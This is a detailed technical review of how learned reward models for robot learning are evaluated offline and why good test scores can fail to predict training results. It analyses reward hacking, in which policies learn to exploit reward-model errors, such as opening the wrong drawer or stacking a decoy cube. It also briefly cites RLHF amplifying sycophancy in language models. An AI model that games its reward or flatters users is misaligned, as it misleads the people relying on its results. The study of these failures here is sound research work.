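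Missed successes do more harm again late in training. When a policy succeeds 85% of the time, a reward model with a TPR of 68.8% and no false positives wrongly rejects 27% of all attempts. Rad and colleagues calculate that the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as 1/t, where t is training time, if the checker misses some successes, and as 1/t² if it misses none. A team with enough demonstrations to get started could therefore use a strict cut-off at first and loosen it once the robot succeeds about half the time, as long as the reward model still rejects failures that the policy can easily repeat.

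## Why a good test score may not carry over to training

Before training, people judge a reward model mostly by *offline evaluation*, in which the model scores a fixed set of recorded attempts and they compare the scores with labels. This test is easy to repeat, and everyone can run it on the same videos. But the result may not predict how well a robot will learn, because many offline measures don't count false positives and a policy in training makes attempts that aren't in the test set.

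### What the offline measures leave out

RoboReward's benchmark ranks models by *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. For N attempts with correct scores r₁ to r_N and predictions p₁ to p_N,

MAE = (|p₁ − r₁| + … + |p_N − r_N|) / N

A one-point error adds the same amount to the mean absolute error (MAE) whether the score is too high or too low, and anywhere on the scale. Suppose a test set has 50 successes, which deserve a 5, and 50 near misses, which deserve a 4. A model that gives everything a 5 has an MAE of 0.5, lower than the 0.67 of the best model on RoboReward's benchmark. But if a 5 counts as success, its false positive rate is 100%. Giving a 2 to an attempt that deserves a 1 adds as much to the MAE as giving a 5 to a near miss, but never causes a false positive.

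*Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the correlation between a model's score at each frame and the frame's position in time. Liang and colleagues compute it on successful videos only, where progress should rise from start to finish. A program that ignored the picture and output the fraction of the video that had passed would get a perfect VOC of 1. It would also give full marks to the last frame of every failure, so its false positive rate would be 100% and its AUROC would be 0.5. VOC can't detect this problem because the test contains no failures. Chen and colleagues, who developed TOPReward, warn that VOC measures only order in time and can't show by itself that a model follows the instruction.

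Real models have the same problem in a milder form. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Qwen3-VL model on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, and compared it with Robometer, which they did not fine-tune. The Qwen model had a higher VOC (0.727 versus 0.652), but its final reward averaged only 0.008 higher for successes than for failures, while Robometer's averaged 0.141 higher.

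*Kendall's tau* does require failures. It compares attempts two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Liang and colleagues use tau to check whether final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. On RoboFAC, the Qwen model got 0.102 and Robometer got 0.436, the reverse of their ranking by VOC. But the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect tau. If every success scores 0.62 and every failure 0.61, every success ranks above every failure, but a cut-off of 0.6 accepts the failures too.

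Balanced accuracy comes closest to the counts that matter in training because it equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index. But it describes only one cut-off. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested Robometer on 459 attempts from a range of laboratories and robots (this Chen is not TOPReward's first author). The AUROC was a respectable 0.818, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the balanced accuracy was 59.8%, so J was only about 0.2. A different cut-off would probably have given a much higher J.

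All of these measures are averages over whichever attempts someone put in the test set.

### Evidence that test scores predict training results

Lee and colleagues tested the link directly on three tasks in Robomimic, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. They measured several reward models' MAE on held-out attempts, then trained policies with each model until the policies stopped improving. More accurate models produced better policies, with a correlation of .83. Lee and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy is an effective guide to training results.

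They also trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks. Each run had 6,000 steps, enough for about 86 full-length attempts. The rewards came from a person, the larger RoboReward model or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move the monkey onto the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
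| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward also has the lower benchmark error of the two models, 0.67 against 0.91. The difference between their policies is unlikely to be due to chance on the monkey task (p is about .01 by Fisher's exact test) and is borderline on the drawer task (about .05). But with only two models to compare, a random guess would pick the better one half the time.

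Robometer's simulated experiments point the same way. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of the model: one that learned only to predict progress, one that also learned to compare videos, and one that also had 1,929 failed attempts in its training data. They tested the versions on attempts from LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks:

| Version | VOC | Kendall's tau | Average reward gap between successes and failures |
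|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Progress, comparisons and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Liang and colleagues then trained policies from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks, with five runs per reward. Policies learned fastest with the third version, which is best on all three measures. These policies needed a quarter to half as many attempts as policies rewarded only for success. The researchers picked these two tasks because policies rewarded only for success eventually solve them almost every time. The experiment therefore shows that a better reward model speeds up learning, but it can't show that a worse one would leave the robot with a permanently bad policy.

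Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, compared four reward models that differ more from one another. They measured each model's root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, in predicting progress on 50 unfamiliar tasks. They then used the models to train real robots on two other tasks. On both, models with lower error led to equal or higher success rates. Grana, the team's own model, had the lowest error and led to 65.0% success at inserting a star and 66.7% at moving tubes to a rack. The best results with any other model were 50.0% and 41.7%.

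The individual gaps are small given only 20 trials on the first task and 12 on the second. On the tubes, for example, 8 successes in 12 against 5 in 12 gives a p of about .41. The agreement in order is more informative, since a random order of four models would match exactly only one time in 24 if there were no ties. However, the robots learned from a fixed set of about 50 recorded attempts per task and never produced new ones for the reward model to judge, so this experiment couldn't detect a policy learning to exploit its reward.

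*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of models that estimate progress, also points out that a better policy doesn't prove the reward model was accurate. The bowl policy trained on RoboReward improved even though most of the success verdicts were wrong.

### How different were the models?

The correlation of .83 depends heavily on which models Lee and colleagues compared. They used one model saved before training and at different stages of it. A model gets better at almost everything as it trains, so any sensible measure would rise along with the quality of the policies.

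One very bad model can produce a high correlation between accuracy and policy success by itself. For example, three checkpoints might have MAEs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and all lead to policies that succeed 80% of the time. Adding an untrained model with an MAE of 1.4, whose policy never succeeds, gives a correlation of .99, although accuracy doesn't help choose among the three useful models.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared models that were all reasonably good. They took Robometer and four versions of it fine-tuned on failures from different sources: a person guiding the arm by hand, a robot policy, videos of human hands, and simulation. They trained π0 with each of the five models on three real tasks, which gave 15 success rates to compare with the offline scores. Offline Kendall's tau had a correlation of .40 with success (p = .139), and offline AUROC had a correlation of .24 (p = .391).

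With only 15 points, a correlation of .40 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.14 to .76, so this doesn't show that offline scores are useless. The offline test clearly identified the worst reward. On the cup-stacking task, the original Robometer estimated about 50% progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training with it cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. Among the other rewards, a better score did not reliably lead to more success after training. On the pouring task, the version fine-tuned on simulated failures scored about the same as the original, but training with it led to 60% success, compared with 35% for the original.

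Two features of the experiment could have weakened the correlation. A person supplied the success label during training, so the reward models' mistakes could do less damage than in a fully automatic loop. The correlation also pools three tasks of different difficulty, and one of them, lifting the lid off a pot, went well with every reward, whatever its offline score.

The two teams' results are compatible. Offline scores seem to be good at separating a broken reward model from a working one, but much worse at choosing between two that work. Cao and colleagues recommend using their error measure only to decide which models to try on a robot first. That seems about right, and their own results give a reason not to use it for more. In a separate experiment on assembling model aeroplanes and cars, they used reward models to decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate most. With SARM2,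 which had the lowest average error of the competing models, the success rates were 33% and 42%, compared with 42% on both tasks when the policy imitated all the actions equally.

### Failures that test sets rarely contain

A reward model for online learning has to judge the learning robot's own failures. In RoboReward's benchmark, the only natural failures come from RoboArena, and the other failures are successes that were relabelled or clipped. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 examples, but the overall score is an average over data sources, and the published figures imply that RoboArena counts for only about 1/22 of it.

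This affects the ranking. GPT-5 comes third of 22 models overall, with an MAE of 0.81, well ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 at 0.91. But on RoboArena, GPT-5 is slightly worse than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with an MAE of 1.03 against 1.00.

When Lee and colleagues removed the artificial failures from the training set of the smaller RoboReward model, its overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena hardly changed (0.81 with them, 0.80 without). Lee and colleagues take this to mean that RoboArena, which uses one type of robot, is too narrow and that artificial failures help a model generalise. They may be right, but the same pipeline made the artificial failures in the training and test sets, so the model may simply have learned to recognise that pipeline's failures. A test with natural failures from many robots would distinguish between these explanations.

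Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models need far more real bad behaviour in their training data, because altering a successful video can't reproduce the failures that occur when a robot keeps reacting to the results of its own mistakes. They tested three reward models on pairs of attempts at the same task from RoboArena, checking how often each model preferred the attempt that people had scored higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 72–77% of the time on picking and placing objects, but only 52–62% on using tools.

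The paper's stronger claim is that the models systematically give bad behaviour too much reward. The pairwise test can't show that, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which score is higher. The evidence comes from individual videos. In one, a robot is supposed to lift a lid without touching a bowl. It knocks the bowl with the lid, and all three models give high rewards.

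Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to one model's prompt. Written descriptions of failures barely helped, but adding images from real failures improved the model's accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed examples of how the reward should fall during the failure. This supports their case, although they didn't train a policy with any of the models.

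Real failures in the test set aren't enough if they come from a different robot than the one being trained. Chen fine-tuned RoboJev, a model that judges whether an attempt succeeded, on 52,598 recorded episodes. One test used 268 new attempts by seven policies on an SO-101 arm, in the same physical setting as some of the training data. Fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy on these attempts from 88.1% to 95.2%. On the 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, balanced accuracy was 79.4% before fine-tuning and 78.2% after. The fine-tuned model therefore had a J of 0.90 on the SO-101 but 0.56 on the unfamiliar attempts.

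Chen also tested RoboJev on 200 public videos from the LeRobot community. The person labelling them couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of the videos, so the accuracy of 93.3% covers only the other 135. Leaving out unclear videos is reasonable in a test, where there is no correct label to compare with, but in training every attempt gets some reward, however unclear the video is.

Robometer's AUROC gives a sense of how much the choice of attempts matters:

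| Attempts judged | Robometer's AUROC |
|---|---|
| 279 recorded attempts in Chen and colleagues' benchmark | 0.930 |
| Drawer attempts by Luo and colleagues' starting policy | 0.850 |
| 459 attempts from various robots, tested by Chen | 0.818 |
| 268 SO-101 attempts, tested by Chen | 0.777 |
| Drawer attempts by policies training on Robometer's scores | 0.603 |

The teams didn't all give Robometer the same number of frames, so some of the spread may come from differences in procedure. Still, the first and last rows give very different impressions of the model. TOPReward's AUROC of up to 0.965 comes from the same 279 attempts as the first row. On that evidence, it detects success in those recordings slightly better than Robometer does, but its AUROC on a learning robot's attempts could be much lower.

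Few of the models with the best offline results have been through online learning:

| Reward model | Offline result | Use in training policies |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | MAE of 0.67 | Online, on real robots and in simulation |
| Robometer | Kendall's tau of 0.64 | Online, on real robots and in simulation |
| Grana | Root mean square error of 0.18 | Recorded attempts only |
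| TOPReward | AUROC of 0.965 | Recorded demonstrations only |
| RoboJev | Balanced accuracy of 95.2% | None |

TOPReward's scores helped a robot learn more from the better parts of 50 demonstrations per task, and the robot did better than with plain imitation on all six tasks. False positives matter less there because the robot imitates a person's recorded demonstrations and can't seek out behaviour that the model overrates. Chen built a way for RoboJev to supply rewards but hasn't measured how they affect learning, and warns that a robot could exploit RoboJev's errors.

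### When does low error guarantee a good policy?

Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to a policy with high regret. *Regret* is the gap in average true reward between the best available policy and the policy that training produces. If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, regret is the difference between the two policies' success rates.

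Suppose that in 1% of the attempts in a test set, the robot holds the bowl above the table and never lets go. The reward model gives those failed attempts a 1 and scores everything else correctly, so its MAE is 0.01. A policy that always holds the bowl in the air earns the maximum reward but never succeeds. If another policy could succeed every time, the regret is 100 percentage points. Making these attempts rarer in the test set can bring the MAE arbitrarily close to zero without changing the regret.

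The guarantee needs a limit on how far the policy's attempts can differ from the test set. Let ε be the MAE, with rewards from 0 to 1. Let C be a number such that no kind of attempt is more than C times as common under the best policy or the trained policy as it is in the test set. The average error on either policy's attempts is then at most C × ε. At worst, the reward model overrates the trained policy by that much and underrates the best policy by the same amount. If training finds the policy with the highest predicted reward, then

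regret ≤ 2 × C × ε

With an error of 0.01 and a C of 5, the trained policy's success rate is at most 10 percentage points below the best. In the bowl example C is 100, so the formula gives an upper bound of 2 on regret, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. If a policy can make a kind of attempt that the test set doesn't contain, no finite C exists.

This suggests that an offline score is more trustworthy when the test set includes more of the failures that the policy might produce, and when the policy stays close to its starting behaviour. Freezing π0, as in the bowl experiment, probably helps keep the policy close because the policy can only make movements that π0 can generate. But freezing π0 doesn't limit C, since the smaller network can still learn to choose one rare movement every time.

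### Three causes of the gap

An offline score can be misleading because *the test set contains different attempts* from the ones the robot makes. This difference exists before training starts, as in RoboJev's drop from 95.2% to 78.2%. In Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' benchmark, all 250 attempts came from two policies other than π0, the policy they trained.

Another cause is that *the policy changes during training*. Early on, most failures are easy to recognise, because the arm misses the object or gets stuck. As the policy improves, more of its failures are near misses, which are easier to mistake for successes. This change in the mix of failures is enough to raise the false positive rate, as in the drawer calculation. It would happen even if a person gave all the rewards and the reward model's outputs were only recorded.

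The remaining cause is *selection of the model's mistakes*. Training makes highly scored attempts more common, and an attempt can score highly because it was good or because the model overrated it. This is a problem even when the model's errors average zero. If 100 equally bad attempts are scored with random, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the robot can repeat the overrated behaviour and gets the same high score again, it will learn that behaviour.

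Schroeder and colleagues compare the success rate according to the reward model with the true success rate after training. If the model's rate is high and the true rate is low, the policy has learned to exploit the model's errors. If both are low, the reward was probably too weak or noisy to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed in the first way, and SOLE-R1 more often in the second. GPT-5's third place on RoboReward's benchmark evidently didn't prevent these failures, although the tasks and scoring were different. The round-nut policy that Gumbsch and colleagues trained with a verdict at every step also learned to exploit its reward model's errors.

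These causes need different remedies. If the test set is unlike the robot's attempts, a team can label some attempts by the starting policy and use them to choose a model or cut-off. If the policy has changed so much during training that its attempts no longer resemble those in the test, the team needs to label new ones from time to time. Selection is harder to deal with, because a policy that can no longer exploit one of the reward model's mistakes may find another. A team would have to keep correcting the model during training or limit how far the policy changes.

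### Separating the causes with saved checkpoints

A team could measure the three causes by training two policies from the same starting point, one on the reward model and one on ground-truth success. It would save checkpoints of both along the way and then:

1. run each checkpoint from the same set of starting positions, without letting the reward model end any attempts;
2. have a simulator, or a person who can't see the scores, label every attempt and its type of failure;
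3. score all the attempts, and the original test set, with the same frozen reward model and cut-off.

The policy trained on ground truth is the control. It changes during training, but it gains nothing from the reward model's mistakes. With invented figures, the false positive rates might be:

| Failures judged | False positive rate | Increase from the row above | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
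| Recorded test set | 5% | | |
| Starting policy | 12% | 7 points | Different attempts |
| Policy trained on ground truth | 15% | 3 points | Changing policy |
| Policy trained on the reward model | 35% | 20 points | Selection of mistakes |

The increases add up to the full gap of 30 points. In this case, collecting a better test set before training would have revealed only 7 of those 30 points.

The two trained policies should have similar success rates when the team compares them. Otherwise, the control's remaining failures may be mostly near misses while the other policy still fails in simpler ways, and the last row will reflect both selection and a difference in skill. Choosing checkpoints by success rate instead of training step would reduce this problem. That may be impossible if the policy trained on the reward model never reaches a high enough success rate, which would also be informative.

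The test also needs many failures. With 100 in each row, the 20-point increase has a margin of about ±12 points and is clearly real. The 3-point increase has a margin of more than ±9 points, so it could easily be zero. These margins don't include differences between training runs. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time needs 500 attempts to produce 100 failures. That many attempts is practical in a simulator but would take days on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues' simulated drawer experiments already include a control trained on true completion. The excess of wrong-object failures in the policies trained on Robometer suggests that selection can be substantial.

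Starting every checkpoint from the same positions allows a more detailed comparison. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of language models that take images, introduces a "newly rewarded failure rate", which measures how often a model's wrong answers after reinforcement learning earn more reward than its earlier answers did. This separates failures that training introduced from weaknesses the model already had. For a robot, the equivalent is a starting position from which the reward model rejects the old policy's attempt but accepts the new policy's attempt, which still fails. The control is still necessary because some of these cases will appear whenever a policy changes.

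A team that can't do a control run could have a second reward model score the same attempts. If the false positive rate rises for the model used in training but stays level for the other, selection is the likely explanation. If it rises for both, the new failures may be harder to judge, or the two models may make the same mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward would be a poor pair because both are built on Qwen3-VL.

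## Failures that look like success

An overall false positive rate averages over every kind of failure. If most failures are easy to recognise, the rate can be low even when a reward model accepts nearly all the failures of one kind. A policy that learns from the model is then rewarded for repeating those failures. Robometer's 0.6 rule has this problem on the drawer task, where it accepts most attempts that open the wrong drawer and hardly any other failures. Luo and colleagues designed CriticHack, published in October 2026, to measure how such a reward model affects a policy.

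### More successes and more wrong drawers

The policy in the main experiment is a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it into a few movements of the arm. It had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward, to open the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 simulated attempts, giving one reward at the end of each attempt. In some runs the reward was Robometer's success probability. In the control runs it was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a fraction of the 54 mm required for success. The simulator measures this distance exactly. The starting policy, the scene and the algorithm were the same, so a consistent difference between the two sets of runs has to come from the reward.

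Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures, in which the upper drawer opens and the task fails. The table shows how these rates changed on the same 512 starting conditions, in percentage points:

| Reward in training | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
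| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's online recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The 1.6-point rise with the true reward has a margin of ±3.6 points, so it could easily be zero. Every Robometer run raised wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, and no control run raised them by more than 4.1. If the choice of reward made no difference, a separation this clean would occur with probability .008. Three more runs with each reward, on a different computer, showed the same pattern (p = .0002 for all 16 runs together).

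After training on Robometer, about 27% of attempts succeeded and 25% opened the wrong drawer. The success rate had risen by ten percentage points, so anyone watching only that number would have had no reason to stop training.

The recipe in the last row is the reward formula from the bowl experiment. Luo and colleagues let every simulated attempt run its full length and applied the formula's early ending only when they added up the reward. The row therefore leaves out any harm from cutting attempts short.

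The team also started from a second policy, in a different drawer layout, that had already been partly trained on RoboReward's and Robometer's scores. Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a true completion reward raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. The effect is smaller here, but the two rewards still differ clearly in wrong-object failures, by 5.3 ± 2.8 points.

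The physical robot, a Franka arm, only ran policies trained in simulation. In each of 120 rounds, it made one attempt with the starting policy, one with a policy trained on Robometer and one with a policy trained on true completion, in random order. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for the policies trained on true completion and 24.2% for those trained on Robometer. The 95% interval for the difference between the two trained groups is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies had more wrong-object failures (9 to 11 in 40 attempts) than any of the three trained on true completion (3 to 5). The tendency to open the wrong drawer therefore carried over from simulation to the physical robot. These trials don't test what happens when a robot learns from Robometer's scores of real video.

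Robometer seems to make this mistake because it hardly uses the part of the instruction that specifies the drawer. Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 simulated attempts at opening the middle drawer, changing only the instruction:

| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score when the middle drawer opened | Average score when the upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
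| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When the instruction asked for a cup, all of Robometer's scores fell to almost nothing, so it does respond to the kind of task. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the top drawer should have scored higher, but the instruction raised the scores of attempts that opened the middle one. RoboReward did no better with the same instruction, giving an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

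### How a good AUROC hides a bad one

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850, which most people would consider good. AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, so it splits exactly by kind of failure:

AUROC (all failures) = λ × AUROC (wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Here 72 of the 424 failures were, so λ is 0.170. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 against those 72 and 0.914 against the other 352, which gives

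0.170 × 0.539 + 0.830 × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer barely distinguished opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one, with an AUROC of 0.539. This weakness is hard to see in the overall AUROC because five-sixths of it comes from failures in which no drawer opened far enough. The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success.

Across 20,992 attempts by the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer's AUROC was 0.372 against wrong-object failures, so these failures usually scored higher than successes. Its overall AUROC was still 0.813. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

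Tests on recorded attempts can suggest that a reward model rarely mistakes failure for success. Liang, Lin and colleagues ranked real-robot recordings from many tasks by each model's final score, and every attempt in Robometer's top tenth was a full success. But the recordings came from policies that had not been trained on Robometer's scores, and few natural attempts fail by completing the action on the wrong object.

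The same formula helps explain why Robometer's AUROC was only 0.603 on attempts made with trained selectors. Wrong-object failures made up 46% of the failures in that set, up from 17%. That shift alone would have lowered the AUROC from 0.850 to about 0.74. The changes in the two separate AUROCs alone would have lowered it to about 0.82. The effects compound because the selectors made more of the failures that Robometer also ranked worse.

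The false positive rate is likewise an average of the acceptance rates for each kind of failure, weighted by each kind's share of the failures. If a study publishes these separate rates, others can calculate the overall rate for a policy with a different mix of failures, which they can't do from the study's overall rate alone.

### Why both outcomes grow

Training on Robometer made wrong-object failures more common, even though it scored successes slightly higher than these failures on average (0.64 against 0.61). This happened because a wrong-object failure only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces, even if a success would score higher still.

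A simplified model of training makes this precise. Suppose training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy. *KL divergence* measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over attempts τ by the new policy, of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)). The number β sets the price of moving, so a large β means weak optimisation. The best policy under this objective is

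π(τ) = π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where r(τ) is the attempt's reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write π* for this policy and rearrange the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Training in this model therefore reweights the attempts that the starting policy already makes. If a share p₀ of the starting policy's attempts have a certain outcome, the new share is

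p = p₀ × (average of e^(r/β) over attempts with that outcome) / (average of e^(r/β) over all attempts)

When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and this becomes

p / p₀ ≈ 1 + (average reward for that outcome − average reward overall) / β

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. On the drawer task, the overall average was 0.32, because most attempts opened neither drawer far enough and scored low. Successes and wrong-object failures both averaged far more than that, so they became more common and the other failures became less common.

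In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had derived the same condition for language models trained on human preferences. Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, grows under weak optimisation if agreeing answers receive more reward on average than correcting ones. They also show that the size of the shift is proportional to p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the probability that the starting model shows the behaviour, so a behaviour it never shows cannot grow in this theory. In real training, however, updating a network's parameters can produce movements that the starting policy never made.

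PPO doesn't solve this exact problem either, so the formula is an approximation for the main experiments. To test it, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts, choosing β so that the average Robometer score rose by as much as it had in training. The formula predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured rises, over all eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. For the second starting policy, it predicted the rise in wrong-object failures closely (3.9 points predicted, 3.8 measured) but only about half of the rise in success (4.1 predicted, 8.4 measured).

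### The rule for yes-or-no verdicts

The arithmetic is simpler when the reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. Suppose that training makes accepted attempts four times as likely relative to rejected ones. If the model accepts 90% of successes, the average weight of a success is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. With invented rates for the other outcomes, the shares change like this:

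| Outcome | Share before | Accepted | Average weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 90% | 3.70 | 24% |
| Wrong-object failure | 10% | 80% | 3.40 | 22% |
| Other failure | 80% | 2% | 1.06 | 54% |

Before training, the model accepts 90% of successes and about 11% of failures, so Youden's index J is 0.79, which suggests a good reward model. Training more than doubles the success rate, but it also more than doubles wrong-object failures. The false positive rate rises from 11% to 32%, even though the model would still classify any given attempt the same way. Precision doesn't reveal this increase either, because training multiplies true and false positives by the same factor and precision stays at 48%.

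For yes-or-no rewards, the rule holds at any strength of optimisation, because an outcome's average weight rises linearly with its acceptance rate. Wrong-object failures become more common whenever the model accepts them more often than it accepts the remaining attempts. In this example, the model accepts about 12% of the remaining attempts, so even a model that rejected 80% of wrong-object failures would make them more common. The acceptance rate for the remaining attempts depends on what else the policy does and rises as the policy succeeds more often, so this amplification is most likely early on, when most attempts fail in obvious ways.

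### When success falls

So far, successes have scored at least slightly higher than wrong-object failures. If the failures score higher, strong optimisation can eventually replace successes with wrong-object failures.

Suppose the acceptance rates in the example are the other way round, 80% for successes and 90% for wrong-object failures, and that the policy can choose between kinds of attempt but can't tell which individual attempts the model will accept. Each kind then gets the weight e^(a/β), where a is its acceptance rate:

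| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 36% | 59% | 6% |
| 30 | 5% | 95% | Almost none |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both replace other failures. Once few other failures remain, the policy can earn more reward only by replacing successes with wrong-object failures, and the success rate drops below where it started. J is 0.68 at the beginning, so a test on the starting policy's attempts would give little warning.

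Luo and colleagues saw this outcome in the runs with trained selectors. A selector can concentrate on whichever of its 24 noise patterns score highest. In one run with GRPO, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53. The average Robometer score more than doubled in both runs. Selectors trained on true completion reached 54 and 58 successes, so the noise patterns were good enough for the task.

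This is easier to notice than the result with the main policy, because the scores and the success rate move in opposite directions. Comparing rated and true success, as Schroeder and colleagues do, would probably reveal it. When successes and wrong-object failures rise together, the true success rate also rises, so the gap between rated and true success is less obvious.

### A check before training

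Since the rule uses only attempts by the starting policy, it can give a warning before any training. Luo and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation's starting conditions. Their studies used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run.
2. Label every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using simulator state or a person watching the videos.
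3. Score every attempt with the reward model under consideration.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The last step requires judging which attempts a failure competes with. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with all attempts. The second task in CriticHack, stacking cubes, shows why comparing with all attempts isn't always right.

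In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a decoy cube lies nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy learned from demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It mostly picks a cube by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% still used the cube in that position after the team swapped the cubes. Because the policy chooses mainly between two positions, stacking the decoy competes with stacking the target.

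Robometer gave higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. With a near-red decoy in the second position, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.67 and stacks of the target 0.55. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% of attempts to 69%. When the team swapped the cubes, the target was in the higher-scoring position, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.

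A third arrangement kept the target in the first position but mixed near-red and blue decoys in training. Robometer gave much lower scores to stacks of the blue decoy. In the near-red attempts alone, the scores still favoured the decoy. But the policy chooses one position for both colours, and the target's position scored higher on average across the two. Luo and colleagues predicted no increase in wrong-object stacks, which again fell to zero.

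The table gives all nine studies. The last column is the change in the wrong-object rate with the learned reward minus the change with a true reward, in percentage points:

| Task and reward | Average score, wrong-object failures | Average score, competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase (made afterwards) | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
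| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase (made afterwards) | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
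| Stacking, near-red decoy first, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, both decoys, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were right, and the team made seven of them before training. Guessing would get all seven right less than 1% of the time. The seven aren't fully independent, though, because several share a starting policy and most use some form of Robometer's score.

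The results also depended heavily on the judgement about which attempts compete. In the two Robometer stacking studies with no increase, the average score across all attempts was only 0.34 and 0.30. Compared with those averages, the decoy stacks at 0.52 and 0.45 would have raised a false alarm both times. Luo and colleagues had evidence for their choice from the starting policy's behaviour, but someone who misjudges which attempts compete could get the wrong answer from correct scores.

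The check predicts the direction of a change but is little help in predicting its size. On the drawer task, the gap between the two averages was 0.29 for Robometer and 0.07 for its recipe, but wrong-object failures rose by about 11 points with both.

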